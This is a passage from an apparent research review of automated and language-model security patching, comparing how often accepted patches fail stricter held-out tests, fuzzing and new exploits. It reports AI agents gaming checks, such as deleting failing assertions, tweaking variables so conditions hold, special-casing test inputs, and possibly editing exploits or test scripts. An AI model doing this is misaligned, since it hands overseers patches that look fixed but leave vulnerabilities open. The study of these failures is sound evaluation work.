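Given the instructor's tests, GenProg patched 60% of the buggy programs and RSRepair 57%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, both tools were more likely to introduce a fault than to fix one. More thorough test suites produced better patches. Trimming the patches to their essential edits made no difference, and choosing the output by a vote among several patches helped very little.

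A patch can fix the failing test and leave the program worse. A student's function for the median of three numbers failed for one of the six possible orderings, where the second number is smallest and the first is largest. GenProg's patch returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the KLEE-based tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. The patch passed all six tests, but the function now fails for two orderings instead of one. For example, it gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8.

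The students' own final submissions also passed the instructor's tests more reliably than the held-out ones, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between students and tools. The students could see only how many tests passed, whereas the tools could run the tests freely. Matching beginners on 20-line programs is a low standard for security work, but the result suggests that people, like tools, can fit a patch to the available tests.

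### When deleting code is the right patch

Some bugs consist of code that should not be there. PHP's function for comparing parts of strings contained an unwanted `if` statement. The developers deleted the statement, and Kali's patch has the same effect because it makes the condition always false.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) examined how common such cases are. They ran a Java version of Kali on 1,918 failed builds from open-source projects, where each build had exactly one failing or crashing test. Kali found a passing patch for 52 builds, only 2 of which had a correct patch. The 52 builds were 2.7% of the total, far below the 26% in Qi and colleagues' benchmark. Ginelli and colleagues suspect that small, selected benchmarks had exaggerated how often deleting code makes the tests pass.

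In 24 of the other 50 builds, the tests were too weak to detect the loss. In 11, a test that fails intermittently happened to pass. In 9, the test was wrong. One of these tests required a report to contain a speed of 10 when the correct value was 0. The patch deleted the line that returns "false" when two reports differ, so any two reports counted as equal. In the last 6, the patch kept the failing assertion from running. For example, one test checked a field only if it was present, and the patch removed the field.

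Developers can still learn something from a wrong deletion, but the two studies disagree about what. Qi and colleagues report that Kali's patches often point to the exact code that needs changing, and they classify 13 of its 24 incorrect patches as touching the same line as the developer's fix. Ginelli and colleagues found any overlap in only 4 of the 14 cases they could compare. They advise against using deletions to locate a fault and regard them mainly as evidence of a problem in the tests. The developers' behaviour supports this, since they changed the tests but not the program in 19 of the 52 builds. In 6 they removed code or reverted an earlier change.

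### How often human security patches fail

Any error rate for automatic patches needs to be compared with the rate for patches written by people. The usual figure is that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to close the vulnerability fully and 5% introducing new ones. The survey *SoK* gives the figure in this form, but the original, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), differs in important ways.

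Li and Paxson collected fixes for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and looked for vulnerabilities that needed more than one change to the code. They set aside those whose changes all came within 24 hours, which left 440, or 14.2% of the total. They examined a random 50 of these by hand. In 26 the first fix was incomplete, in 17 it introduced a new error, and 4 cases had both problems.

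Applying the sample's proportions to the 14.2% gives about 7% incomplete (0.52 × 14.2%) and about 5% with new errors (0.34 × 14.2%). Adding these two figures would count the 4 overlapping cases twice. In the sample, 39 of 50 had at least one problem, which gives about 11%, with a statistical range of roughly 9% to 12% because the sample is so small. The 5% includes new errors of any kind, not just new vulnerabilities.

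All these figures probably understate the problem. Li and Paxson could find a follow-up fix only if its description mentioned the vulnerability or the earlier change. The typical incomplete fix took half a year to complete, so faults in some recent patches may not have been found yet. An incomplete fix that nobody noticed counts as a success here, though someone attacking it directly might find the gap.

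Li and Paxson's 11% is not directly comparable with GenProg's record, in which 16 of the 18 defects with a passing patch had no correct one. Li and Paxson counted faults that developers had already found and repaired, while Qi and colleagues searched for a counterexample to every GenProg patch. The human patches had also reached the project's code, often after review, whereas GenProg's patches had only passed a script.

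### What carried over to language models

Some evaluation scripts written since GenProg have also been faulty. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that tests coding agents on real software issues. Correcting the code that extracts results from test logs changed the verdicts on 64 patches in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another version that overlaps with it.

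The gap between visible and held-out tests also appeared with language models. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues review, language models repaired programs using visible tests that a model had generated. Of the patches that passed, 22% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% from GPT-4o, both now old models, failed the held-out tests. After further revision against the visible tests, more patches passed, but the shares of passing patches that failed the held-out tests rose to 25% and 36%.

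GenProg's near-total failure does not carry over directly to language models. They can write code that exists nowhere in the program, so a stricter check may still leave a useful number of correct patches. But they can also write wrong patches that GenProg could not have built from existing statements, including ones that special-case the test's input.

Deleting code may be an even easier way to pass the tests in security work than it was in 2015. GenProg's deletions passed when only one test exercised the faulty feature, and vulnerability repair often starts with one exploit and few other tests of the same code.

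## Accepted patches re-scored with stricter tests

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often language models' accepted patches are wrong. A repair system first produces patches that pass the usual checks, and the researchers then run held-out checks on those patches. Smith and colleagues used the same design earlier on students' homework, but the newer studies use real vulnerabilities in widely used software.

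The main result is the share of accepted patches that the stricter tests reject. This share is only an estimate of how many accepted patches are wrong, because the stricter tests still accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. Each figure therefore depends on how the researchers built the tests. Other researchers attack accepted patches with new exploits or ask experts to grade them, but the studies here rely mainly on automatic tests.

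### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, contains 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities from open-source projects. Each comes with a crashing input and the developers' fix. Meta tried a simple patch generator on an easier subset of 113, in which the cause lies within a single function. The generator gives a language model the functions in the crash's stack trace (the function calls in progress when the program stopped) and prompts it to rewrite one of those functions. If the result doesn't compile or still crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.

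With the models of that time, about 60% of cases ended with a patch that compiled and stopped the crash, but only 5% to 11% ended with one that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the stricter checks reduced the share from 61.1% to 5.3%, rejecting more than nine in ten of its accepted patches.

Meta's script makes the comparison using a form of differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences.

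1. It takes one copy of the program with the developers' fix and another with the model's patch.
2. It runs both on a varied set of inputs from fuzzing.
3. It chooses a place to compare them. The two patches may change different functions, so the script traces the calls that lead to each and finds the deepest function that both routes share. It then looks at the function that called that one.
4. After the patched code has returned, it uses a debugger to record the arguments, local variables and return values there.
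5. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs. It also ignores fields with "build" or "time" in their names, which had caused false alarms.
6. It rejects the patch if any remaining value differs.

Suppose the developers changed `read_length`, the model changed `copy_name`, and `parse_record` calls both. The script compares the variables of whichever function called `parse_record`, so a patch could pass even if it puts the right check in a different function than the developers did. A patch that skips the copy would fail because it would leave an empty name in that calling function.

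This method can fail a good patch that gives the same final result as the developers' version but holds different intermediate values. It can also pass a wrong patch if the inputs never exercise the difference. In some of Meta's cases, the original crashing input never reached the point of comparison in the developers' version. The script counts the two versions as equal if both time out, and it may miss differences in printed text. Meta's eight-byte function returns nothing and changes none of its caller's variables, so deleting the copy might leave no difference for the debugger to find.

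Meta's team and security experts reviewed 44 patches by hand to see how well the comparison worked. All the patches came from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, and had passed the fuzzing.

| Reviewers' verdict | Comparison accepts | Comparison rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 |

The comparison caught 32 wrong patches that fuzzing had missed. But only 5 of the 12 patches it accepted were correct, which suggests that the generator's real success rate was below the reported 5% to 11%. The sample includes too few correct patches to show much about how often the comparison rejects correct ones. A test that wrongly rejected 40% of correct patches would still accept all five about 8% of the time.

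Llama 4 Maverick stopped the crash in 73 cases, 29 of which needed more than one attempt. The number was still rising at the tenth iteration, which Meta takes as a reason to allow more retries. However, a patch only had to build and stop the crash on replay to be counted. Superficial patches also became more common with retries, so some of the added patches are probably wrong. Meta suggests letting the model answer that it cannot fix the bug, though this might lower the success rate.

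### Tests that developers wrote for their own fix

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test to catch it if it returns. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses these tests as held-out checks. Its benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, including the PHP and Python interpreters. Unlike crash replay, the developers' tests also specify what the program should do with the crashing input. For example, one Python test passes invalid arguments to a function that used to crash and requires it to raise a `TypeError`.

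The researchers tested three repair systems. PatchAgent, as Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *PATCHEVAL*, gives a language model some of the tools a human programmer would use, including a patch verifier and a language server, which looks up information such as where the program defines a function. San2Patch works from the logs of a failure and uses "tree of thought" prompting, in which a model proposes several lines of reasoning and pursues the most promising. SWE-agent is a general coding agent that explores a project, edits files and runs commands.

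Yu and colleagues ran each system with two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times per vulnerability, for a total of 6,270 attempts. They counted a patch as accepted if it stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests.

| System and model | Attempts with an accepted patch | Attempts that also pass the later tests | Accepted patches that fail the later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
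| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |
| All | 47.1% | 27.1% | 42.3% |

Of the 2,952 accepted patches, 1,250 failed the stricter tests. PatchAgent produced far more accepted patches than SWE-agent, but each one was no more likely to be correct. For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, every accepted patch failed, and retrying on these mostly produces more wrong patches. For 65, every accepted patch passed. Another 71 had both passing and failing patches, so a better way of choosing among patches could help there.

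One example is PHP's `range()` function, which returns the values between two endpoints, either numbers or characters. Internally, PHP gives each type a code, such as 5 for floating-point numbers and 6 for strings. The vulnerable code added the two arguments' codes and treated both arguments as numbers if the sum was below 12. In the call `range(9.9, '0')`, the first argument has code 5. The second is a string holding a single digit, which gets code 7, normally the code for an array. The sum is 12, so the function treated both arguments as strings and crashed when it tried to read text from the number 9.9.

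The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each code. Since 5 is below 6, the call now takes the numeric route and returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to about 0.9. The generated patch left the faulty sum in place and, just before the point of the crash, added a check that raises an error if either argument is not a string.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP allows a mixture of numbers and strings here, so the generated patch raises an error on a valid call. It therefore fails the developers' new test, which checks for the ten numbers. The patch does close the vulnerability, and its error can appear only on calls that the old code would have misread, but it is still wrong because it doesn't provide the behaviour PHP guarantees.

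Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' own and found that 680 (54%) were in the right place but violated a specification or documented behaviour. Another 515 (41%) changed a different function from the one the developers changed. In one of these cases, Python crashed when a program created a syntax-tree object after deleting an attribute that all such objects must have. The generated patch made the general-purpose function where the crash occurred tolerate the missing value, while the developers' patch stopped the program from creating the invalid object.

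The researchers attributed the remaining 55 to poor coding practice, which can also have security consequences. One patch to the compiler project LLVM checked for integer overflow by doing the addition and testing whether the result was smaller than the original value. C++ does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so a compiler may treat overflow as impossible and remove the check.

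Patches that passed the later tests were usually, but not always, correct. Of the 1,702 that passed, the researchers judged 1,266 (74.4%) equivalent to the developers' fix, 264 functionally correct but slower or less clear, and 172 (10.1%) wrong because they circumvented a check. Some of these 172 deleted a failing assertion (a statement that stops the program when a condition is false) or changed a variable just before it so that the condition held. Others allocated far more memory than the program needed, much like the 8,192-byte buffer in the opening example. Counting these 172 along with the patches that failed raises the share of accepted patches judged wrong from 42% to 48%.

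### Crashes whose cause lies elsewhere

A sanitizer report shows where a program failed, which may be far from where it first went wrong. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that agents tend to edit near the crash anyway. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed 92 of these outside the functions in the stack trace, but 64% of Codex's patches for those 92 changed a function in the trace and still passed crash replay.

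One such case comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function separately and packs 15 or more into an array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code still handled them as a packed array, so it read an ordinary value as the array's address.

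The developers corrected the threshold. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, which came from an assignment to part of a string, but a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an out-of-bounds read. If the first argument was an array, the check passed, and the program used that array's contents as the entire argument list and continued with the wrong values without reporting an error.

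PatchBench consists of 213 tasks in which the developers' fix lies outside the stack trace. To build its stricter checks, Shen and colleagues ran two kinds of fuzzer on each vulnerable program for ten minutes each. One, which follows the original exploit's path and then branches off, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability. The other, an ordinary fuzzer, found a median of 4. A patched program must process or refuse all of these inputs without a sanitizer error.

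On harmless inputs, the patched program must produce the same output, such as decoded values and generated files, as a reference fix that the researchers prepared by hand. It must also pass every unit test that the reference fix passes. Shen and colleagues avoided Meta's comparison of internal variables because it can reject patches that behave correctly.

A rule that allows patches to reject inputs that used to crash would settle the earlier dispute about the eight-byte buffer. A length check and a bounded copy would both pass, since they print the same text for short strings and neither overflows on long ones. But the same rule could also accept the patch to PHP's `range()`, unless the project's unit tests happened to include that call.

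The researchers tested 11 agents, some built on leading models of mid-2026. The table shows five of the agents and the average for all 11. Atlantis is a repair system built for a US government competition.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops all the crashing inputs | Keeps intended behaviour | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
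| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Counting every patch that stopped the original crash would overstate the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. It would also rank some agents wrongly. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks.

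Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stricter tests. In 41 of them, it added a check near the crash that did not stop other inputs from triggering the same flaw. Buttercup, another competition system, prevented an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the entire block of code that extracts metadata from encrypted connections.

The factor of 1.83 applies to vulnerabilities that the researchers chose because they are hard to trace. Fewer than a third of the vulnerabilities in SEC-bench had a fix outside the stack trace, so crash replay may be less misleading on a typical mix. When the researchers reviewed the Codex and Atlantis patches that had passed all of PatchBench's checks, they found that about 7% still left part of the cause unfixed.

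### Fixes that a model may remember

Benchmark scores can mislead even when the patches are correct, because most benchmarks use public vulnerabilities and a model may have seen the developers' fixes during training. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of this on SEC-bench, where Codex passed 97.3% of tasks by stopping the original crash. They scored how similar each patch was to the developers' fix, comparing the changed lines and the surrounding logic but ignoring comments and the wording of error messages.

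Across three agents, an average of 25% of patches were similar enough to the published fix to count as memorised. The average was 11% when the underlying models worked alone and saw only the relevant code. The researchers suggest that exploring the whole project gives a model more context, which helps it recall the fix.

A patch can resemble the developers' fix without having been memorized, however. Many fixes are short bounds checks in obvious places, and two programmers could easily write the same one. The researchers chose their similarity cut-off by having people judge whether pairs of patches were alike, not why. An agent that can read the whole project and test its work should also arrive at the developers' fix more often without remembering it, which could explain part of the increase from 11% to 25%.

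To make remembered patches less useful, Shen and colleagues moved the vulnerabilities in PatchBench into newer versions of the same projects. They also renamed variables and rearranged the surrounding code so that the published patch no longer fitted. The share of suspiciously similar patches fell to between 0% and 1.4%. The drop doesn't cleanly measure how much memory had helped, because PatchBench's vulnerabilities also have causes that are harder to find. A remembered fix still closes the vulnerability it was written for, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new one.

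### Why the rejected share varies so much

Wei and colleagues obtained a much lower rejection rate with PatchEval, a benchmark whose runnable part has 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. They tested ten language models and three agents, and told them which functions were vulnerable. The best combination repaired 53 of the 230. Altogether, 638 patches passed the security test, and 557 of those also passed the unit tests, so the unit tests rejected only 13%.

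| Study | What an accepted patch has passed | Stricter check | Accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Build and crash replay | Fuzzing and comparison of internal values | 91% |
| Shen and colleagues | Crash replay | More crashing inputs, comparison of outputs, unit tests | 45% |
| Yu and colleagues | Crash replay and existing tests | Developers' later tests | 42% |
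| Wei and colleagues | Security test | Unit tests | 13% |

The 13% doesn't show that patches in these languages are safer, because Wei and colleagues' first stage had already removed many of the wrong patches. They took most of their security tests from material that developers or others had published, often tests that accompanied the official fix, so this stage resembles Yu and colleagues' second stage. Wei and colleagues' second stage used ordinary unit tests, which are part of what a patch in PVBench had to pass to be accepted. Meta's 91% reflects an unusually demanding comparison, older models and a generator that could rewrite only one function.

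The studies differ just as much in what they call "strict." In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 23 Python vulnerabilities and counted a repair as successful if the original exploit no longer worked. They call this standard strict, and it is stricter than unit tests alone, but the other studies use it as the weak check. The best model repaired 5 of the 23. Most failed attempts changed the wrong code or produced an unusable patch, so the result mainly shows that the models struggled to write patches at all. It does not show how many of the patches counted as successful were wrong.

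The same paper mentions a human repair that shows the limit of its standard. In 2020, the developers of PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, only partly fixed a vulnerability, and attackers could still use the library to run code. That fix may well have stopped the original exploit.

A strict check also becomes less informative once the system receives its results. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues gave each model the reason its patch had failed and let it try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 52 repairs to 134 after ten rounds. Some of this improvement must be real, because many first attempts had failed on syntax errors. But the tests were no longer held out, and the researchers had no other set to show how many of the 82 additional patches passed without being correct.

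They also asked two language models to judge patches without running them. The models agreed with the tests in 76% to 81% of cases, but roughly four in five of these patches had failed the tests, so calling every patch wrong would have matched the tests about as often.

### Correct patches that strict tests reject

One objection to all of these figures is that a vulnerability can have several good fixes, while a test may accept only one. Some tests in PVBench check the exact wording of an error message. One test for the library libxml2 supplies an invalid file and expects a particular sentence about a circular definition. A patch that safely rejected the file with a different message would fail.

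Yu and colleagues sorted all 1,250 rejected patches into three kinds of failure, with no category for a valid alternative fix, so their review doesn't show how often the stricter tests rejected a valid patch. They also counted a patch as missing the root cause if it changed a different function from the developers' fix, although a vulnerability can sometimes be closed properly in more than one place.

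A public correction gives an idea of how large the problem can be. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti Pinheiro, 2026) introduces CVE-Bench, one of several benchmarks with that name, built from 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python projects. Five models each attempted every vulnerability under three sets of instructions, for 60 runs per model. Many official fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had a language model write hidden ones. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the official fix. This confirms that a test accepts one correct fix, but not that it accepts other correct fixes.

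On 28 May 2026, Gatti Pinheiro reported that five of the security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting them raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. With 60 runs per model, that is 2 to 4 more solved runs each, or 12 to 18 of the 124 solved after the correction. The original tests had therefore rejected about 10% to 15% of the patches now considered correct.

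Most failures remained after the correction, and the best model still solved only half of its runs. One patch to JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, shows why hidden tests were needed. The vulnerability let attackers bypass a defence against forged requests, which another website can make a logged-in user's browser send. The defence exempted certain kinds of request, and the model correctly identified the exemptions as too broad, but it removed the wrong one and left the vulnerable route open. The patch still passed all of the project's existing tests, and the model received no sign of the error.

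PatchEval had a similar fault. According to its documentation, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), some of the original security tests came from the projects' own regression tests and were tied too closely to one way of writing the fix. Its maintainers released a revised version, PatchEval-Verified, on 24 July 2026. The new tests are meant to check whether the vulnerability is still exploitable. They are also stronger in some respects, and a task's official fix may now fail them.

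The best score on the revised benchmark is 193 of 230, compared with 53 in the original study. False rejections may explain some of the difference, but no model appears in both sets of results, and the agent software also changed. Each test environment also contains a copy of the original fix, so a score is meaningful only if the agent was kept from reading it.

Careful design can keep a test from rejecting many valid patches. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only PatchBench's comparison of outputs and found that none was a valid fix. This supports their method, but they were judging their own test, and with only 18 patches from one agent, occasional mistakes are still possible.

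The later tests would have to reject correct patches very often to explain the PVBench results. Of the 2,952 accepted patches, 1,530 passed these tests, and Yu and colleagues considered them functionally correct. If the tests wrongly rejected 15% of correct patches, the upper end of the range for CVE-Bench, about 1,800 of the accepted patches would be correct and the other 39% would still be wrong. For only 20% to be wrong, the tests would have to have rejected more than a third of all correct patches.

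## Attacking patches that have already been accepted

The stricter tests in PVBench and PatchBench existed before any system wrote its patch. But open-source fixes are public, so a real attacker can read one and look for what it misses. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) builds this step into a repair system. Once a patch has stopped the known exploit, an AI agent studies the patched program and tries to break it again.

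### How P2Patch works

P2Patch starts from a description of a known vulnerability, which gives the type of weakness, the code involved and the route from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation. The agents don't get the vulnerability's public identifier, the official fix or any published exploit, and they can't search the web. A control program, which isn't a language model, then runs these steps.

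1. An agent called the exploiter writes a proof of concept. It has three attempts to trigger the flaw in the original program, and if all three fail, the run ends without a patch.
2. A second agent, the patcher, changes the program. The control program reruns the exploit, and the patcher may correct its work twice.
3. The exploiter sees what the patcher changed and looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability.
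4. If the new exploit works on the patched program, it is a bypass and becomes a permanent requirement. The patcher must now block both the bypass and the original exploit.
5. The attack and repair repeat for up to four rounds, or until the exploiter finds nothing.
6. The control program replays the earlier bypasses and rejects the patch if any of them works again. It then runs the regression tests, and counts a failure against the patch only if the original program passes the same test.

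Two people then review each surviving patch for lost functions, weakened security code and interference with tests. They don't know which model or set-up produced the patch.

Meta's generator also retries, but each retry is another chance to pass the same check, whereas every successful attack in P2Patch makes the check harder to pass.

### Broken builds and edited exploits

Running an exploit has three possible outcomes. "Reproduced" means it ran and the vulnerable behaviour occurred, and "blocked" means it ran and the behaviour did not occur. "Inconclusive" covers everything else, such as a failed build, a timeout or a missing test file.

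P2Patch gives neither agent credit for inconclusive runs. If they counted as failed attacks, a patch that broke the build would seem to stop every exploit, because there would be no program left to attack. GenProg's PHP patches passed tests in a similar way when they crashed the script that ran the tests. Counting inconclusive runs as successful attacks would instead give the exploiter credit whenever the tools failed.

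A patch can also get a "blocked" result by breaking the program, for example by making it refuse every archive. P2Patch relies on regression tests and human reviewers to catch such patches. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) builds a check into the security test itself. Each test also tries a permitted action at the same point in the program, such as loading a tool after the operator has allowed it, and a clean result counts only if that action succeeds. None of the deliberately broken set-ups Garware tested passed as fixed. However, if the permitted action fails for an unrelated reason, even a real violation counts as inconclusive.

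P2Patch's two agents work on the same files, so each could easily cheat. The exploiter could add a weakness to the program and then exploit it, and the patcher could delete an exploit or rewrite it so that it always failed. To prevent this, P2Patch saves a copy of the program's source code before each of the exploiter's turns and then undoes any edits outside the exploit folder. Before each of the patcher's turns, it saves a copy of the exploit folder and then undoes any changes there, including added files and redirected links. P2Patch relies on the reviewers to catch interference with the build or the project's own tests.

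Other systems rely on instructions. For example, the prompt for Wang and colleagues' repair agent, Kumushi, tells the model never to edit build or test scripts. Restoring the files is more reliable because it works even if the model ignores its instructions.

### A path check that compared characters

The library plexus-utils, which many tools for the Java build system Maven use, unpacks archives. A file name inside an archive can contain `../`, which means "go up one directory", so a malicious archive could write files outside the folder chosen for it. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's full path. In simplified form, this is the check and its replacement from 2025:

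```java
path.startsWith(folder)                                   // 2016
path.startsWith(folder + "/") || path.equals(folder)      // 2025
```

The 2016 version compares characters, not directory names. Suppose the program unpacks an archive into `/srv/site`.

| Name in the archive | Where the file would go | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `css/main.css` | `/srv/site/css/main.css` | Allows | Allows |
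| `../evil.txt` | `/srv/evil.txt` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `../site-old/index.html` | `/srv/site-old/index.html` | Allows | Refuses |

The path in the last row begins with the characters `/srv/site`, but the file is in a neighbouring folder. Adding the slash makes the comparison end at a directory boundary. The 2025 version also converts both paths to canonical form before comparing them, which resolves symbolic links.

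For more than nine years, the library would have appeared fixed to anyone who replayed the reported attack. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026) now lists the gap as a separate vulnerability.

The commit record in openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) shows that GitHub's Copilot coding agent and a human contributor wrote the 2025 fix. They added four tests, including one for a folder with a similar name. Another test has a check that cannot fail, because the malicious file name goes up two directories but the check looks for the escaped file only one directory up. That test is still useful because it also requires the program to raise an error.

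Iranmanesh and colleagues also gave the original 2016 flaw to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's first patch, written without an attack to guide it, blocked the route through the neighbouring folder.

### How often the patches could be bypassed

The main experiment used 101 vulnerabilities, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both exploiter and patcher. In 41 runs (41%), the exploiter bypassed a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. It found 68 bypasses in total. The regression tests had not yet been run on these patches, but such tests rarely check for remaining security holes.

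Repaired patches were not clearly safer. The exploiter found a bypass in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the runs that reached each successive round. The last two figures come from only 15 and 8 runs, and only patches that had already failed reached those rounds. In four runs, the exploiter was still finding bypasses when the run hit the limit.

The control program rejects an exact repeat of an earlier exploit but doesn't check that a bypass uses a different route. Some bypasses may be the same attack in another encoding, so Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on distinct bypasses. This matters less when judging whether a patch protects, because a re-encoded attack that works still means the patch failed.

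To score the finished patches, the researchers wrote 390 exploits by hand and hid them from the agents. Of these, 324 work on the original program and fail on the officially fixed one. The other 66, covering 40 vulnerabilities, work on both, so they test whether a patch blocks routes that the official fix leaves open. For comparison, the same coding agent patched each vulnerability in a single pass, with the same description but no exploit and no later attacks.

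| Method | Routes closed by the official fix that the patch blocks | Routes left open by the official fix that the patch blocks | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 78.1% | 42.1% | $0.45 |
| P2Patch | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |

These are averages over vulnerabilities, with a zero for each vulnerability for which a method produced no accepted patch. On the routes that the official fix closes, the full method did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on 3 and the same on 81.

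Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. A version that gave the patcher one exploit but never attacked the resulting patch scored 80.9% and 47.1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the single pass. The repeated attacks never lowered a score, and the first round had the largest effect on the routes that official fixes left open.

Showing the patcher a working exploit can make its patch block fewer attacks. For a flaw in the Java library Hutool, the single-pass patch blocked four of five held-out exploits, all of which used routes that the official fix closes. After seeing a working exploit, the patcher concentrated on that route, and its patch blocked only one of the five. The exploiter then failed to break this patch, although the other four exploits still worked, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a patch is complete.

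Of the 101 vulnerabilities, 98 ended with an accepted patch. Despite the repeated attacks, the regression tests and the human review, 22 of those patches left open at least one route that the official fix closes. The true number may be higher, because people wrote the held-out exploits and could have missed other routes.

### Results with other models

The researchers repeated the full method with three other models.

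| Model | Runs with a bypass | Accepted patches | Officially closed routes blocked | Officially open routes blocked | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 47% | 100 | 92.1% | 79.5% | $2.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 98 | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35% | 94 | 82.1% | 60.8% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 31% | 66 | 59.4% | 40.0% | $0.16 |

Each model attacked its own patches, so a low bypass rate can reflect a weak attack as well as a sound patch. GLM 5.2 found the most bypasses and also finished with the best patches. GPT-5.6-luna found the fewest, and human reviewers rejected 26 (28%) of its patches that had passed every automatic check, compared with only one of Haiku's.

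The extra spending also complicates the comparison with a single pass. For $2.09, a developer could run Haiku's single pass four times or use a stronger model once, and the study tested neither. But DeepSeek V4 Flash with the full loop cost only nine cents more than Haiku's single pass, and it blocked more of both kinds of route.

Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model of 2026, so its 41% may not apply to the leading models, which should be better at both writing patches and breaking them. All four models may have been trained on some of the official fixes, which could raise the scores of every method.

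### Patches from other repair systems

Iranmanesh and colleagues used the same held-out exploits to score three published systems on C and C++ vulnerabilities, all running on Haiku 4.5. Two of them, PatchAgent and San2Patch, were also in the earlier re-scoring by Yu and colleagues. The third, LoopRepair, chooses where to edit by tracing how bytes of the crashing input flow through the program. The table counts only patches for routes that the official fix closes.

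| System | Patches scored | Block every held-out exploit | Leave at least one working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair | 29 | 10 | 19 (66%) |
| San2Patch | 28 | 17 | 11 (39%) |
| Claude Code, single pass | 41 | 29 | 12 (29%) |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 12 | 4 (25%) |
| P2Patch | 39 | 34 | 5 (13%) |

LoopRepair had accepted all 29 of its patches because each stopped the crashing input it was given, but 13 of them blocked none of the held-out exploits. It produced no patch for another 10 vulnerabilities. In total, it fully closed 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities that the researchers could score.

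The systems worked on different subsets of the vulnerabilities and started from different information, so the table does not rank them fairly. LoopRepair is also sensitive to its set-up. When Wang and colleagues ran it on another 178 vulnerabilities, its analysis tool gave usable output on only 5. Still, the shares of incomplete patches from San2Patch and PatchAgent are not far from the 42% that Yu and colleagues found with developers' later tests, though the method here was quite different.

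### Gaps in the official fixes

An attack route remained open for 40 vulnerabilities, or 40% of the benchmark. Li and Paxson's figure for human security patches is much lower, at 7%, but it counts only gaps that developers later noticed, and the benchmark isn't a random sample of fixes.

To find out whether the gaps mattered, the researchers searched the projects' later history and determined what had happened to 23 gaps within the scope of the original report. Developers had closed 14 of them, typically about two years after the first fix, with plexus-utils taking the longest. In 12 of those 14 cases, the later change or the issue behind it named the same defect, so the developers were fixing the defect rather than just tidying the code. The other 9 gaps were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects. An open gap isn't always exploitable, because some are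 in library functions or command-line tools that an outsider may not be able to reach.

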